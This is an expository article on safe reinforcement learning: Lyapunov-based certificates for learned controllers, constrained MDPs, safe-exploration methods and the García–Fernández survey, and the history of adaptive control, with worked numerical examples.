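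The aim is to find a region of attraction, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside and from which it eventually reaches its target. A level set of a Lyapunov function v contains all states where v is at most some number c. If v decreases at every step throughout a level set, that set is a region of attraction. A region of attraction serves much the same purpose as the recoverable region in Simplex.

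The algorithm checks the decrease on a grid of states. At each grid point x, with action u chosen by the policy, it requires

v(μ(x, u)) + Kβσ(x, u) < v(x) − Mτ

where μ is the predicted next state and σ its uncertainty. The factor β sets how many multiples of that uncertainty to allow for, and K limits how fast v can change from one state to another. The left-hand side is therefore a pessimistic estimate of v at the next step. The margin Mτ covers the gaps in the grid: no state is further than τ from a grid point, and M limits how much the change in v can differ between states a unit distance apart.

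Suppose v is 1.00 at a grid point, the model predicts 0.90 for the next step, and the uncertainty could add up to 0.06. With a grid margin of 0.02, the pessimistic value for the next step must be below 0.98. It is 0.96, so the point passes. If the uncertainty could add 0.09, the pessimistic value would be 0.99 and the point would fail. More data nearby might reduce the uncertainty enough for it to pass.

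Learning begins with a policy that is safe in some small region. The algorithm visits the states and actions inside the certified region where the model is most uncertain, provided the next state will also lie inside. It then updates the model, improves the policy and recomputes the region. If the policy update shrinks the region, the algorithm can return to the previous policy.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that the certified region lies within the true region of attraction with at least a chosen probability, if the error bounds on the model hold everywhere. They also assumed a limit on how abruptly the dynamics can change. These assumptions are weaker than assuming the dynamics are known, but the engineer still has to justify them before learning starts.

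Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, using a small neural network as the policy and an initial model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown, the control had improved, and the pendulum had never fallen. But they did not use the error bounds from the proof, which are conservative and slow down learning. They set β to 2 instead, which makes the bound reliable at each state separately, but not at all states at once. The bound is more likely to fail somewhere across thousands of grid points, so the theorem does not fully cover the absence of falls.

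They used the learner's own value function as v. Their printed derivation that v decreases ends with an inequality pointing the wrong way. Without discounting, the value function does decrease, for the reason Tedrake gave, but with discounting it can rise. With γ = 0.9, for example, a state with a value of 10 and an immediate cost of 0.5 leads to a state with a value of 9.5/0.9, or about 10.6. A discounted value function is therefore only a candidate Lyapunov function, and the grid check has to establish whether it decreases.

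The grid limits the method to small systems. A pendulum has two state variables, so with 100 values for each, it needs 10,000 points. A robot with two joints has four state variables and needs 100 million points, and Perkins and Barto's three-joint arm has six and would need a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where it matters.

### Learning the Lyapunov function

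The choice of v also limits the region that a method can certify. As with Simplex, a quadratic v gives only ellipsoids, which may fit the true region badly. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) trained a neural network to represent v so that its level sets could take other shapes.

Richards and colleagues designed the network so that v is always zero at the target and positive elsewhere, by defining

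v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x)

where φ is a neural network with several outputs. This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. They also restricted each layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output. As a result, v is zero only at the target, whatever values training gives the weights.

The network's structure does not ensure that v decreases as the system moves. Training only penalises increases, so the algorithm has to check the decrease again after each update. It repeats the following cycle:

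1. Find the largest level set on which v provably decreases, using a grid check like the one above.
2. Sample states from a slightly larger level set and simulate each of them forward.
3. Label a state safe if its trajectory ends inside the certified set, and otherwise unsafe.
4. Train the network to place the safe states inside its level set and the unsafe ones outside, with a penalty wherever v increases at a safe state.

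The certified set can shrink between cycles, and it is not guaranteed to grow to fill the true region of attraction. On a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque, it grew to cover most of that region, more than either of two standard methods covered. One of those methods, which searches for a polynomial Lyapunov function, could not account for the torque limit, and Richards and colleagues acknowledge that this is why its region was small.

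This method certifies an existing policy but doesn't make it safer. The simulations in step 2 also start outside the certified region, so a real robot could not run them safely. Richards and colleagues suggest simulating with a learned model such as Berkenkamp's and certifying the result with that model's error bounds.

### Learn, search for a counterexample, retrain

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together. They replaced the grid with a program that searches all states in a chosen domain for a counterexample. Their systems run in continuous time, so the program checks that V is positive and its rate of change V̇ is negative everywhere except at the target.

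The part of the algorithm that trains is called the learner. It samples states and minimises the average of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))

plus V(0)², with the target at zero. This total, the empirical Lyapunov risk, is zero if no sampled state violates the conditions and V is zero at the target. The network for V starts with random weights. The controller starts from a standard linear design, because training from a random controller rarely works.

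The other part, the falsifier, looks for a state that satisfies

Σ xᵢ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0)

Any such state is a counterexample. The falsifier uses dReal, a solver that determines whether formulas over real numbers have solutions. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) explains that dReal can handle networks made of linear maps and smooth sigmoid-type functions, which is why Chang and colleagues used that kind of network.

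A one-dimensional example shows the loop at work. Take the earlier system ẋ = −x + x³ and replace the disturbance with a control action u = −kx. With k = 0, the state returns to zero from anywhere between −1 and 1 but runs away from anywhere beyond. The aim is to find a controller that works from −1.2 to 1.2. To keep the calculation short, let V(x) = x² and train only k. Then

V̇ = 2x²(x² − 1 − k)

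The loop could run as follows:

1. The learner starts with k = 0 and samples the states 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. V̇ is negative at all three, so the risk is zero and the learner changes nothing.
2. The falsifier searches the whole interval and returns x = 1.1, where V̇ is about 0.51.
3. The learner adds 1.1 to its training states and raises k to 0.22, which makes V̇ negative there.
4. The falsifier searches again and returns x = 1.2, where V̇ is still positive.
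5. The learner adds 1.2 and raises k to 0.45.
6. The falsifier finds no counterexample, because x² is never more than 1.44 and 1 + k is now 1.45. The loop stops.

In the first step, the controller had a perfect training score but would have let the state diverge if it started at 1.1. Good results on sampled states do not guarantee good results on the states between or beyond them.

dReal allows a small numerical error, but only in one direction. If it reports that no counterexample exists, that is correct. If it reports one, the state may only come close to violating the conditions. A false counterexample does no harm, since the learner just trains on an extra state.

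The condition involving ε excludes a small ball around the target. V and V̇ are both zero at the target, so the strict conditions fail there, and rounding errors interfere with the check nearby. The check therefore proves that the system reaches the ball and then stays within the smallest level set containing it, but not that the system converges to the exact target. Chang and colleagues regard movements within the ball as physically insignificant.

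Passing the check also guarantees safety only inside a level set of V that lies entirely within the domain. If the domain is a square and the level sets are ellipses, a system that starts in a corner may leave the square while V is still falling, and nobody has checked what happens outside. Chang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favours larger level sets.

They applied the method to drone landing, keeping a wheeled vehicle on a path, and balancing robots with several links. They report verified regions significantly larger than those from linear and polynomial methods. A two-link balancing robot has four state variables, and a grid over four variables already requires a lot of computation. But the solver's task is NP-hard, so its running time can also grow very quickly with the size of the network and the system.

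The method also brings back the assumption that Perkins and Barto admitted to, because the falsifier checks only the equations that the engineer provides.

### Trained certificates and verified ones

By 2026, learning a controller and its Lyapunov function together had become a common approach. *PolarNet* (2026) describes several methods that use a learner and a falsifier, and others that have no falsifier. Much of the recent work is on reducing the computation needed to search for counterexamples.

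*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains controllers and Lyapunov functions that depend on changing parameters of the system. During training, it uses projected gradient descent instead of solvers like dReal, which take a lot of computation. The descent starts from a sampled state and repeatedly moves it in the direction that worsens the violation of the Lyapunov conditions, while keeping it within the domain. The worst states become training data. A second stage is designed to enlarge the region of attraction.

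A gradient search is a sensible way to find training data, but it can't replace verification. In the one-dimensional example with k = 0, a search for the highest V̇ that starts at 0.5 moves towards zero, where V̇ rises to 0 but never above it, so it misses the violation at 1.1. A search that starts at 0.8 moves the other way and finds it. More starting points make a miss less likely, but however many there are, finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

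Several networks, including the one from Richards and colleagues, are positive away from the target by construction, so this property needs no separate proof. *PolarNet* also ensures that the function has only one critical point, where its slope is zero in every direction. In continuous time, V̇ is the slope of V multiplied by the system's velocity, so at a second critical point V̇ would be zero however the system moved, and the decrease condition would fail. Even with only one critical point, the condition can fail at other states if V slopes upward in the direction the system moves.

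The word "certificate" can therefore refer to very different levels of evidence. Perkins and Barto proved their condition by hand for one pendulum and one arm. A grid check with a proper margin, or a complete solver that finds no counterexample, proves the certificate's conditions for a given model and region. Neither a low training loss nor a gradient search that finds no violation proves anything about states outside the sample. A plot of the learned function can look the same in all these cases, so readers need to find out which checks were done after the last training update.

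### A Lyapunov function for a safety budget

Chow and colleagues used the term Lyapunov function differently. In their work on constrained MDPs, it is an upper bound on the safety cost that the system can still expect to incur, and it does not indicate whether a machine settles at an equilibrium.

For a safety cost c(s) in each state and a limit d on the total, a policy π has to satisfy

c(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, π) L(s′) ≤ L(s) for every state s

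where the sum runs over the possible next states. L must also be zero at the end of a run and at most d at the start. The condition says that the cost now, plus the expected allowance for the rest of the run, must fit within the current allowance. Adding up these inequalities along a run cancels all the intermediate values of L, which leaves an expected total cost of at most L at the start, and therefore at most d.

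This turns one limit on the whole run into a separate condition at each state, which dynamic programming can handle. To construct L, Chow and colleagues start with a baseline policy that stays within the limit. They work out how far its expected cost falls below the limit and distribute the difference over the states.

Suppose the robot with two routes makes two trips, with a limit of 0.02 expected falls in total. The baseline always takes the long route and never falls, so it leaves the whole budget unused. If the budget is split equally between the trips, the allowance is 0.02 before the first trip and 0.01 before the second. If p is the probability of taking the short route on the first trip, the condition is 0.05p + 0.01 ≤ 0.02, so p can be at most 0.2. The same bound applies to the second trip. The robot can keep to this bound on each trip without exceeding the total, and its expected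 reward of 16.6 is the highest the limit allows.

This addresses a weakness of methods that learn how heavily to penalize harm. The robot that adjusted its Lagrange multiplier fell about 50 times before the multiplier was high enough. Chow and colleagues object that such methods keep within the limit only in the long run, whereas every policy that satisfies their own condition also keeps within it during training, if L is accurate. When the transition probabilities are unknown and neural networks estimate the costs, errors in the estimates can let a policy exceed the limit.

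Their proof of optimality also needs a strong assumption, that the baseline is close enough to the best policy, compared with the unused budget, for the policies allowed by L to include that best policy. On a single trip, with the limit at 0.02, the best policy takes the short route with probability 0.4. A baseline that takes it with probability q leaves 0.05(0.4 − q) of the budget unused, but the assumption requires at least 2(0.4 − q), so it holds only if q is already 0.4. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and the two-trip example reached the best reward without it. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify, and their practical algorithms choose L by a simpler rule that the proof does not cover.

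They write that, to the best of their knowledge, the theorem is the first to connect optimality in a constrained MDP with Bellman's principle, but Haviv and Piunovskiy had both studied that connection years earlier.

A system can meet the conditions for one kind of Lyapunov function but not the other. If the safety cost counts only collisions, a frictionless pendulum that swings forever without hitting anything satisfies Chow's condition with L = 0, as long as discounting or a time limit keeps the total finite, but it is not asymptotically stable. The damped pendulum that breaks a glass on its first swing is asymptotically stable but unsafe.

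Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a two-dimensional planning task and reported a better balance between performance and safety than earlier methods. The algorithms choose an action by comparing the values of the possible actions. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that they do not extend easily to continuous actions such as motor torques, which most robots need.

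## Safe exploration and the surveys that defined the field

An early version of Perkins and Barto's Lyapunov method appeared in March 2002 at Safe Learning Agents, a symposium held by the artificial intelligence society AAAI in Palo Alto, California. Safe learning had a name by then but was not yet a field, and the symposium's ten papers also covered an assistant for car drivers, "user-agent value alignment" and social pathologies among adaptive agents. In *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, Bryson and Hauser (2002) planned to model the limits on what primates can learn, because they suspected these limits help an animal adapt while staying safe.

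The contributors disagreed about what "safe" meant. The designers of the driver's assistant wanted a system that would never make a driver more likely to choose wrongly than without it. Another contributor called an agent safe if people could predict and analyse what it had learned, and therefore considered reinforcement learning poorly suited to building safe systems.

Over the next decade, much of the work called safe reinforcement learning dealt with the narrower problem of how a learner can try unfamiliar actions when some could destroy it.

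### Finding out that an action is fatal

A learner that explores at random has to visit a dangerous state to learn that it is dangerous. If a fall destroys the two-route robot, the robot cannot learn from the fall. On the short route, the first fall comes on average on the twentieth attempt.

A better exploration rule can't solve this. Two worlds could differ only in what one action does in one state, with the action being harmless and profitable in the first world but fatal in the second. Until the learner tries that action in that state, its observations have the same probabilities in both worlds. A learner that is certain never to take the action in the second world will therefore never take it in the first. It can safely tell the worlds apart only with information from outside its own trials. In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández likewise write that a learner cannot completely avoid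 undesirable situations in high-risk environments without some external knowledge.

Alexander Hans and three co-workers published one of the first methods aimed directly at this problem, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, in 2008. As García and Fernández describe it, a transition is fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ, and an action is unsafe in a state if it leads to a fatal transition. The learner also has a cautious policy to fall back on, which maximises the smallest single reward still to come instead of the return. One way to write such a rule is

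M(s, a) = min over s′ of min{ r, max M(s′, a′) }

where the outer minimum covers every next state that can follow and the maximum covers the next actions.

This differs from Heger's worst-case criterion, which is based on the worst total reward. Suppose one route always gives rewards of 5, −100 and 200, and another always gives 1, 1 and 1. The first route totals 105 and the second 3, so the first is better on both the average and the worst-case total. But its smallest single reward is −100, so the cautious policy takes the second route. If −100 represents a crash, the cautious policy is right, because a crashed robot cannot go on to collect the 200.

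The learner then gradually tries all the actions it classifies as safe in each state. García and Fernández note that this requires storing a lot of data and becomes intractable with many states and actions. The method also relies on the designer to give every fatal event a reward below τ.

### Teachers

Another source of outside information is a teacher, which can be a person or a simple controller. García and Fernández trace the idea of a program that takes advice to John McCarthy in 1959.

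The simplest way to use a teacher is as a starting point. Martín H. and de Lope, who won the helicopter hovering task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, used an evolutionary method, which repeatedly varies a set of policies and keeps the best. They put several error-free teacher policies into the initial set and allowed only slight changes to them. The competition scored only performance after learning, but staying close to the teachers also made crashes during learning less likely.

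Abbeel and Ng recorded a teacher's demonstration flights, fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to them, computed a policy from the model and then tested that policy on the real helicopter. The policy search runs offline, so a crash during it does no damage. But the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the policy, and the helicopter may still reach a state that no demonstration covered.

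A teacher who stays available during learning can deal with such states, but somebody has to decide when the teacher should act. In Jeffery Clouse's "ask for help" method (1997), the learner asks for advice when its highest and lowest action values in a state are close together, which Clouse took as a sign of uncertainty. García and Fernández object that in a maze the true values of different moves are often similar, so the learner would keep asking no matter how much it had learned. The method can also fail to ask when the learner needs help. Before its first fall, the two-route robot values the routes at 10 and 8, and this wide gap would make it look confident when it knows least about the danger.

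Other methods leave the decision to the teacher. Vidal and co-workers (2013) gave a person a joystick with a button that punishes the robot and takes control away from it. The person then moves the robot to a better position and presses a second button to let it continue learning. Someone must watch the robot constantly. García and Fernández add that people are inconsistent, since a teacher may step in once but not in a very similar situation later, or may change their mind about what is risky.

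Rosenstein and Barto proposed that the teacher and the learner share control. The robot carries out a weighted average,

a = k × (learner's action) + (1 − k) × (teacher's action)

with k between 0 and 1. Averaging works for small corrections, but two safe actions can have a dangerous average. If the teacher would steer left around a tree and the learner would steer right, the robot may drive straight into it.

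### PI-SRL and the edge of the known

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, made the request for help depend on how familiar a state is. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), starts with a baseline controller that performs the task safely but not very well. The learner stores cases, each consisting of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the state's value. A state is known if it is close enough to a stored case, and its risk is

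risk(s) = 0 if the nearest stored state is closer than θ, and 1 otherwise

Risk here does not mean the probability of harm. It means that the learner has no experience nearby and would have to guess.

PI-SRL first learns to imitate the baseline by letting the learner act while it is still collecting cases. In a known state, the learner repeats the action from the nearest case. In an unknown state, the baseline takes over and the learner stores the baseline's action. When the memory is full, the algorithm deletes the least-used cases. The learner acts during collection because simply recording everything the baseline does did not work. In informal tests with the helicopter task, García and Fernández stored 600,000 cases from 100 episodes, and the resulting policy still crashed continuously. Small differences between the stored action and the one the baseline would have chosen added up until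 the helicopter drifted into states unlike any in memory.

Next, the learner tries to improve on the baseline by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its actions in known states. The noise occasionally pushes the system slightly outside those states, and the baseline then takes over until the system is back in a known state. After each episode, the learner updates its memory only if the total reward was close to the best so far, so that it doesn't copy actions from episodes that went badly. García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter. If σ is zero, the learner never improves on the baseline. With a larger σ, it finds new behaviour sooner but is more likely to have an accident.

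García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and running a simulated company, where the accident to avoid was bankruptcy. They offer no proof that the algorithm prevents accidents, and claim only that the baseline should steer the learner away from catastrophic errors "or, at least," make them rarer. They also assume that similar actions in similar states have similar effects, and that no known state is an error state.

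Both assumptions can fail near a cliff. If a stored state is 0.3 m from the edge and θ is 0.5 m, the definition treats the edge as known. The all-or-nothing risk function causes a related problem. By the time a state counts as unknown, it may be too late for the teacher to help, as the function's designers acknowledged in their 2015 survey. In 2013, García, Acera and Fernández replaced it with a function that makes the learner more likely to follow the teacher the farther it moves from familiar states.

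Measuring risk by familiarity can also miss random danger. If a teacher demonstrates the short route ten times and happens not to fall, every state along it becomes known and is assigned zero risk.

### Being able to get back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) examined the assumption of ergodicity behind many earlier guarantees for exploration algorithms. An environment is ergodic if some policy will eventually take the agent from any state to any other. No mistake is permanent in such an environment, so the agent is free to try everything. Most physical systems are not ergodic, since they would break before the agent had explored very much.

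Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restricted the agent to policies that preserve this property with a probability chosen by the user, called the safety level. In García and Fernández's account, the agent may visit a state only if it can get back from there to where it started. With a safety level of α, the requirement is

P(the agent can still return to its starting state) ≥ α

If a fall strands the two-route robot, the probability that it can still get home is 0.95 after one trip on the short route, about 0.90 after two and about 0.86 after three. A safety level of 0.9 therefore allows two such trips in the robot's entire life, whereas a limit on falls per trip resets every day.

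Moldovan and Abbeel proved that finding the best policy guaranteed to meet such a requirement is NP-hard, so they developed an efficient algorithm that searches only some of the safe policies. Every policy it can return is safe according to the model, but it may miss a better one that is also safe.

Within that smaller set, the agent prefers policies that teach it more, because it earns a bonus for each move in proportion to the number of neighbouring unknown states the move would reveal. Moldovan and Abbeel adapted this bonus from R-max, an earlier method that assigns the highest possible value to every unknown state to encourage the agent to visit it. PI-SRL treats unknown states as dangerous, whereas a returnability constraint lets the agent explore them as long as it can return afterwards.

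The experiments included exploring Martian terrain, where the method did better than classical exploration methods. The classical methods had fewer restrictions, but their agents could get stuck early and miss the rest of the map.

Returnability is an imperfect definition of safety. It allows a robot to knock someone over and then drive home, but it rules out a rover descending a slope it cannot climb back up, even if that is the only way to reach its goal and nothing at the bottom can hurt it. The agent also needs a model to work out whether it can return, so errors in the model can be dangerous.

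*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests this on another simulated Mars rover. The rover starts on fairly flat ground, with a hill that it can't climb to one side and a crater that it can't leave to the other. It learns about the terrain with a Gaussian process, the kind of model that Berkenkamp and colleagues later used for certifying a pendulum's controller. The experiment compares several ways of exploring:

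| What the rover checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Both safety and the ability to return | Explores over 80% of the area it can safely reach, including the ground around the crater |
| Safety only | Soon reaches a place with no safe path to its next target |
| Ability to return only | Concludes from its model that it can reach every state, so nothing is off limits |
| Neither, with random moves | Attempts an unsafe action after some exploration |

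The rover that checked only whether it could return satisfied the ergodicity requirement, but according to a model in which the crater was not an obstacle. Checking for a way back therefore has to be combined with a separate judgement about which moves are safe.

### The survey of 2015

By the time García and Fernández submitted their survey in December 2013, researchers had proposed dozens of methods but had no agreed way to organise them. The survey, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in August 2015, divides the methods into those that change the objective and those that keep the objective but change how the learner explores. Each branch has four groups, if the three uses of outside knowledge in the second branch are counted separately.

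| Branch | Group | Idea | Drawback according to García and Fernández |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Worst case | Maximise the worst return | Too pessimistic |
| Objective | Risk-sensitive | Combine return and risk in one score | Misses danger early in learning |
| Objective | Constrained | Maximise return within limits | Often computationally intractable |
| Objective | Other | Use criteria from finance | Little evidence beyond simple problems |
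| Exploration | Initial knowledge | Start from what a teacher knows | Later exploration can still be catastrophic |
| Exploration | Demonstrations | Derive a policy from a teacher's examples | Teacher's quality limits the learner |
| Exploration | Teacher advice | Let a teacher help during learning | Often reacts to the current state, perhaps too late |
| Exploration | Risk-directed | Steer exploration with a measure of risk | Misses danger early in learning |

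Gehring and Precup's method (2013) is an example of risk-directed exploration. Their learner tracks the average size of each action's temporal differences in Q-learning and subtracts w times that average from the action's value when choosing what to do. Suppose the two-route robot has already learned that the short route is worth 9.5. The temporal difference then has size 0.5 after a successful trip and 9.5 after a fall, so the average size is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 9.5 = 0.95. On the long route, the temporal difference is always zero. The robot therefore prefers the long route once w is above about 1.58.

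Unlike Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, this approach does not distort the stored values, so the owner can still recover the risk-neutral policy. But before the first fall, the robot's estimate for the short route settles at 10 and the surprises stop. The route then looks perfectly predictable, which is why García and Fernández say such methods miss danger early on.

The two branches overlap because changing the objective also changes how a learner explores, and García and Fernández acknowledge that constrained methods could belong to either. As a result, they place Moldovan and Abbeel's work under changed objectives and Hans and co-workers' under changed exploration, even though both concern the same problem.

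Sorting methods by what they change also obscures when they provide protection. García and Fernández observe that most methods in the first branch are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little regard for accidents during training. The methods that protect a robot during training are mainly those in the second branch, along with the constrained methods in the first.

### Why there was no common benchmark

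The survey also classifies 30 methods or groups of related methods by the kind of risk they address, such as variance, surprises, error states, lost ergodicity, unfamiliar states and whatever a human teacher considers dangerous. García and Fernández say this variety makes it difficult to design a benchmark problem, because methods with different safety objectives lead to different safe policies. For example, Heger's algorithm and PI-SRL produce completely different policies.

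García and Fernández illustrate this with a grid world from Geibel and Wysotzki. An agent moves between squares, but with probability 0.21 it goes in a direction it did not choose. It earns 1 for reaching either of two goals, one of which is next to an error state. Entering an error state ends the episode with a reward of 0 and no other penalty. García and Fernández found that heading straight for the error states gives a return with no more variance than heading straight for a goal. The worst-case return is the same for every policy, so a worst-case criterion cannot distinguish between them either. Only a method that counts error states separately can detect the problem in this grid world.

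A shared benchmark would therefore have had to use one definition of safety, and methods designed for other definitions would have done badly on it regardless of their quality. García and Fernández hoped instead for a measure of risk that would apply to any task, though they described finding one as an open problem. As an example, they suggested measuring how much the learner knows about a state, and PI-SRL uses a measure of this kind.

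The same classification shows how little the field had in common with control engineering. Of the 30 entries, 21 are model-free and only six are model-based. Fewer than a third had been applied to tasks with large or continuous sets of actions, which are typical of motorized systems. García and Fernández saw the shortage of model-based methods as a weakness. They called model building "a key ingredient of research and progress" because a learner with a model can predict what an action will do before taking it.

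### What the survey left out

Engineers had been using models in this way for years, but the survey cites almost none of their work. It cites a standard textbook on robust control, but nothing on the Simplex architecture, runtime assurance or reachability analysis, including Gillula and Tomlin's 2012 work on a quadrotor. It also cites nothing on synthesising shields, although researchers applied those to reinforcement learning only later.

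Perkins and Barto's 2002 paper is also missing from the list, although it has "Safe Reinforcement Learning" in its title and appeared in the same journal. The list does include two works that Barto wrote with Rosenstein. Perkins and Barto write of problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", and García and Fernández's definition contains the same words. The 2012 paper on PI-SRL has only the first part, "ensure reasonable system performance", followed by different words about the agent's safety. Neither the 2012 paper nor the survey attributes the wording to anyone.

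The two sentences differ in when they require safety, and this matters more for the field than their resemblance. Perkins and Barto require safety "at all times", while García and Fernández require it during learning, deployment or both. A learner like Heger's, which must fall once before it becomes cautious, does not meet the first standard but can meet the second.

Perkins and Barto's method also wouldn't have fit easily into the survey's categories. A Lyapunov function is outside knowledge, but it limits the available actions so that every choice is acceptable, rather than providing a starting policy, a demonstration or advice. Perkins and Barto mention another approach that would have been just as hard to place. Gordon (2000) used a model checker, a program that tests a system against a formal specification, to approve each change to an agent's policy before the agent used it. The survey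 doesn't cite that work either.

The omission of Simplex is striking because several of the methods in the survey resemble it. García and Fernández's 2012 paper describes the baseline in PI-SRL as a "backup policy". The method of Geramifard and co-workers is even more similar to Simplex. Their learner uses a model that is at least partly known to check each proposed action, and gives control to a teacher if the action might lead to a forbidden state.

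Simplex switches to the backup at the edge of a region from which the backup can certainly recover, while PI-SRL switches at the edge of what the learner has seen. If the cart approaches a wall at 2 m/s and the closest stored case at that speed is 1 m from the wall, a θ of 0.3 lets the learner keep control until the cart is 0.7 m away. The Simplex calculation required the backup to take over at 0.94 m. If noise makes the cart accelerate fully for 0.1 s at 0.71 m, it will have 0.49 m left and need 0.72 m to stop. Switching at the edge of a recoverable region would prevent this crash, but calculating that region requires a model of the cart, and PI-SRL was meant for tasks where no accurate model is available.

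The survey also says little about constrained Markov decision processes, where the limit is on a separate safety cost, although this later became the field's usual formulation. It cites Altman's 1992 technical report but not his 1999 book. Its introduction to constrained methods mentions limits on "other types of expected utilities", but the constraints it discusses are minimum returns, maximum variance, ergodicity and rules specific to one application. García and Fernández object to constrained methods partly because these methods define risk through the return or its variance, but that objection doesn't apply to a separate cost such as a count of collisions.

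In 2012, García and Fernández recommended reviews by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) and by Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2008), but their later survey lists only Geibel and Wysotzki's. It also omits Pecka and Svoboda's 2014 overview of safe exploration, which came out after García and Fernández had submitted their manuscript.

### How later work used the definition

García and Fernández's definition outlasted many of the methods they surveyed, and researchers were still using it in 2024. Its flexible wording probably helped, because researchers working on risk-averse objectives, teachers or constraints could all adopt it without changing their methods. But the methods in two papers that cite it may offer very different kinds of safety.

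Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues brought safe exploration to a wider audience in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed it among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They acknowledged the large literature on robustness, risk-sensitivity and safe exploration, and argued that researchers could study accidents without assuming a superintelligent machine. Their main concern was whether existing methods would still work for autonomous systems in large, open-ended settings.

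Many methods from this period depend on a setting that someone can describe in advance. A rover can check its route home if it has a map, and a teacher can demonstrate helicopter hovering because people know what the helicopter should do. In an open-ended setting, it may be unclear which states count as fatal, or what returning to the start would mean after people have reacted to the system's actions.

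## Learning-based control as common ground for two communities

In the 1950s, some thirty years before Q-learning, control engineers were building controllers that learn while they run, which they called adaptive control. Much of the early work was on autopilots, because an aircraft responds differently at different speeds and altitudes, and an autopilot with fixed settings works for only a narrow range of them.

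Both fields draw on Bellman's dynamic programming. In 1959 Bellman and Kalaba used the word "adaptive" for decision problems in which the designer knows very little about the dynamics. A year later, Feldbaum argued that a good action on an uncertain system must both probe the system to learn about it and be cautious enough to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, compare the conflict between probing and caution to the one between exploration and exploitation in machine learning.

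### Adaptive control and the demand for a proof

An early adaptive method, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusts a controller setting θ by

θ̇ = −η e ∂e/∂θ

where e is the gap between the plant's output and the desired output, and η is a step size. The setting moves in whichever direction shrinks the squared error. This is gradient descent, which researchers in pattern recognition were also using at the time. But the rule could make a plant unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged far enough behind the measured error. From the mid-1960s, engineers therefore began with a Lyapunov function and chose an adjustment rule that made it fall.

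A small example shows how this works. Suppose a plant obeys ẋ = ax + u and the engineer doesn't know a. The controller applies u = −kx and raises k at the rate k̇ = x². Let

V = ½x² + ½(k − a − 1)²

Its rate of change is (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x², which is never positive. Both x and k therefore stay bounded, and x approaches zero. The controller does not need the value of the unknown a, which is used in the proof.

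The controller can do this without learning the value of a. With a = 1, starting from x = 2 and k = 0, x first rises to about 2.24 and k settles at about 3.24. Starting from x = 0.5, k settles at about 2.12. Both values of k stabilise the plant, though neither is an estimate of a. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, call it a notable achievement of the field that many adaptive controllers meet their goal without collecting enough data to identify the plant.

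The proof assumes that the equation is exact. If a constant push of 0.1 also acts on the plant, x never reaches zero, so k keeps rising. If the controller also acts with a delay of 0.1 seconds that the engineer left out of the model, the plant becomes unstable once k passes about 15, which takes roughly 26 hours. Researchers recognised this kind of weakness around 1980 and spent much of the decade on remedies. One of them, the dead zone, stops the adjustment when the error is small. If k stops rising whenever x is within 0.05 of zero, k stays near 3.24, because the push then holds x at about 0.045.

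Aircraft flew with adaptive controllers before this theory existed. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 research aircraft with such a controller broke up in flight, killing its pilot. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident in which a crew was lost on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. An electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment started the accident and the adaptive controller contributed to it, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. NASA later used ideas from that controller for its Space Launch System rocket.

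Control engineers had also learned to distrust optimality without stability. Vernade and colleagues write that the literature is full of designs that are optimal on paper but too fragile to use. John Doyle showed in 1978 that linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulators, a well-known class of optimal controllers, have no guaranteed stability margins.

### Reinforcement learning as adaptive control

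Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* at the American Control Conference in Boston. The paper explained reinforcement learning to control engineers in terms from their own field, and the magazine *IEEE Control Systems* printed it in April 1992.

Most adaptive controllers followed a reference trajectory, but Sutton and colleagues pointed out that finding the trajectory is often the hard part. Someone designing a two-legged robot may not know how its limbs should move, but can specify that it should move forward, keep its balance and avoid damaging itself. This is an optimal control problem, and few adaptive methods existed for such problems. Almost all of them were indirect, meaning that they estimated a model and recomputed the best controller as the model changed, which takes a great deal of computation for a nonlinear system.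 Q-learning is direct because it never forms a model.

The article also shows how separately the fields had been working. According to Sutton and colleagues, the control engineering method most similar to Q-learning was Jalali and Ferguson's from 1989, and the two methods had been developed independently.

Sutton and colleagues mention safety only in passing, in the example of the robot that should avoid damage. They call Q-learning's need to keep trying every action in every state "a weak condition", because any algorithm that solves the problem would have to meet it. But it is probably the most demanding condition in the paper for an engineer working with a real aircraft. A convergence proof also covers only the eventual policy, whereas the Lyapunov proof above bounds x at every moment from the start.

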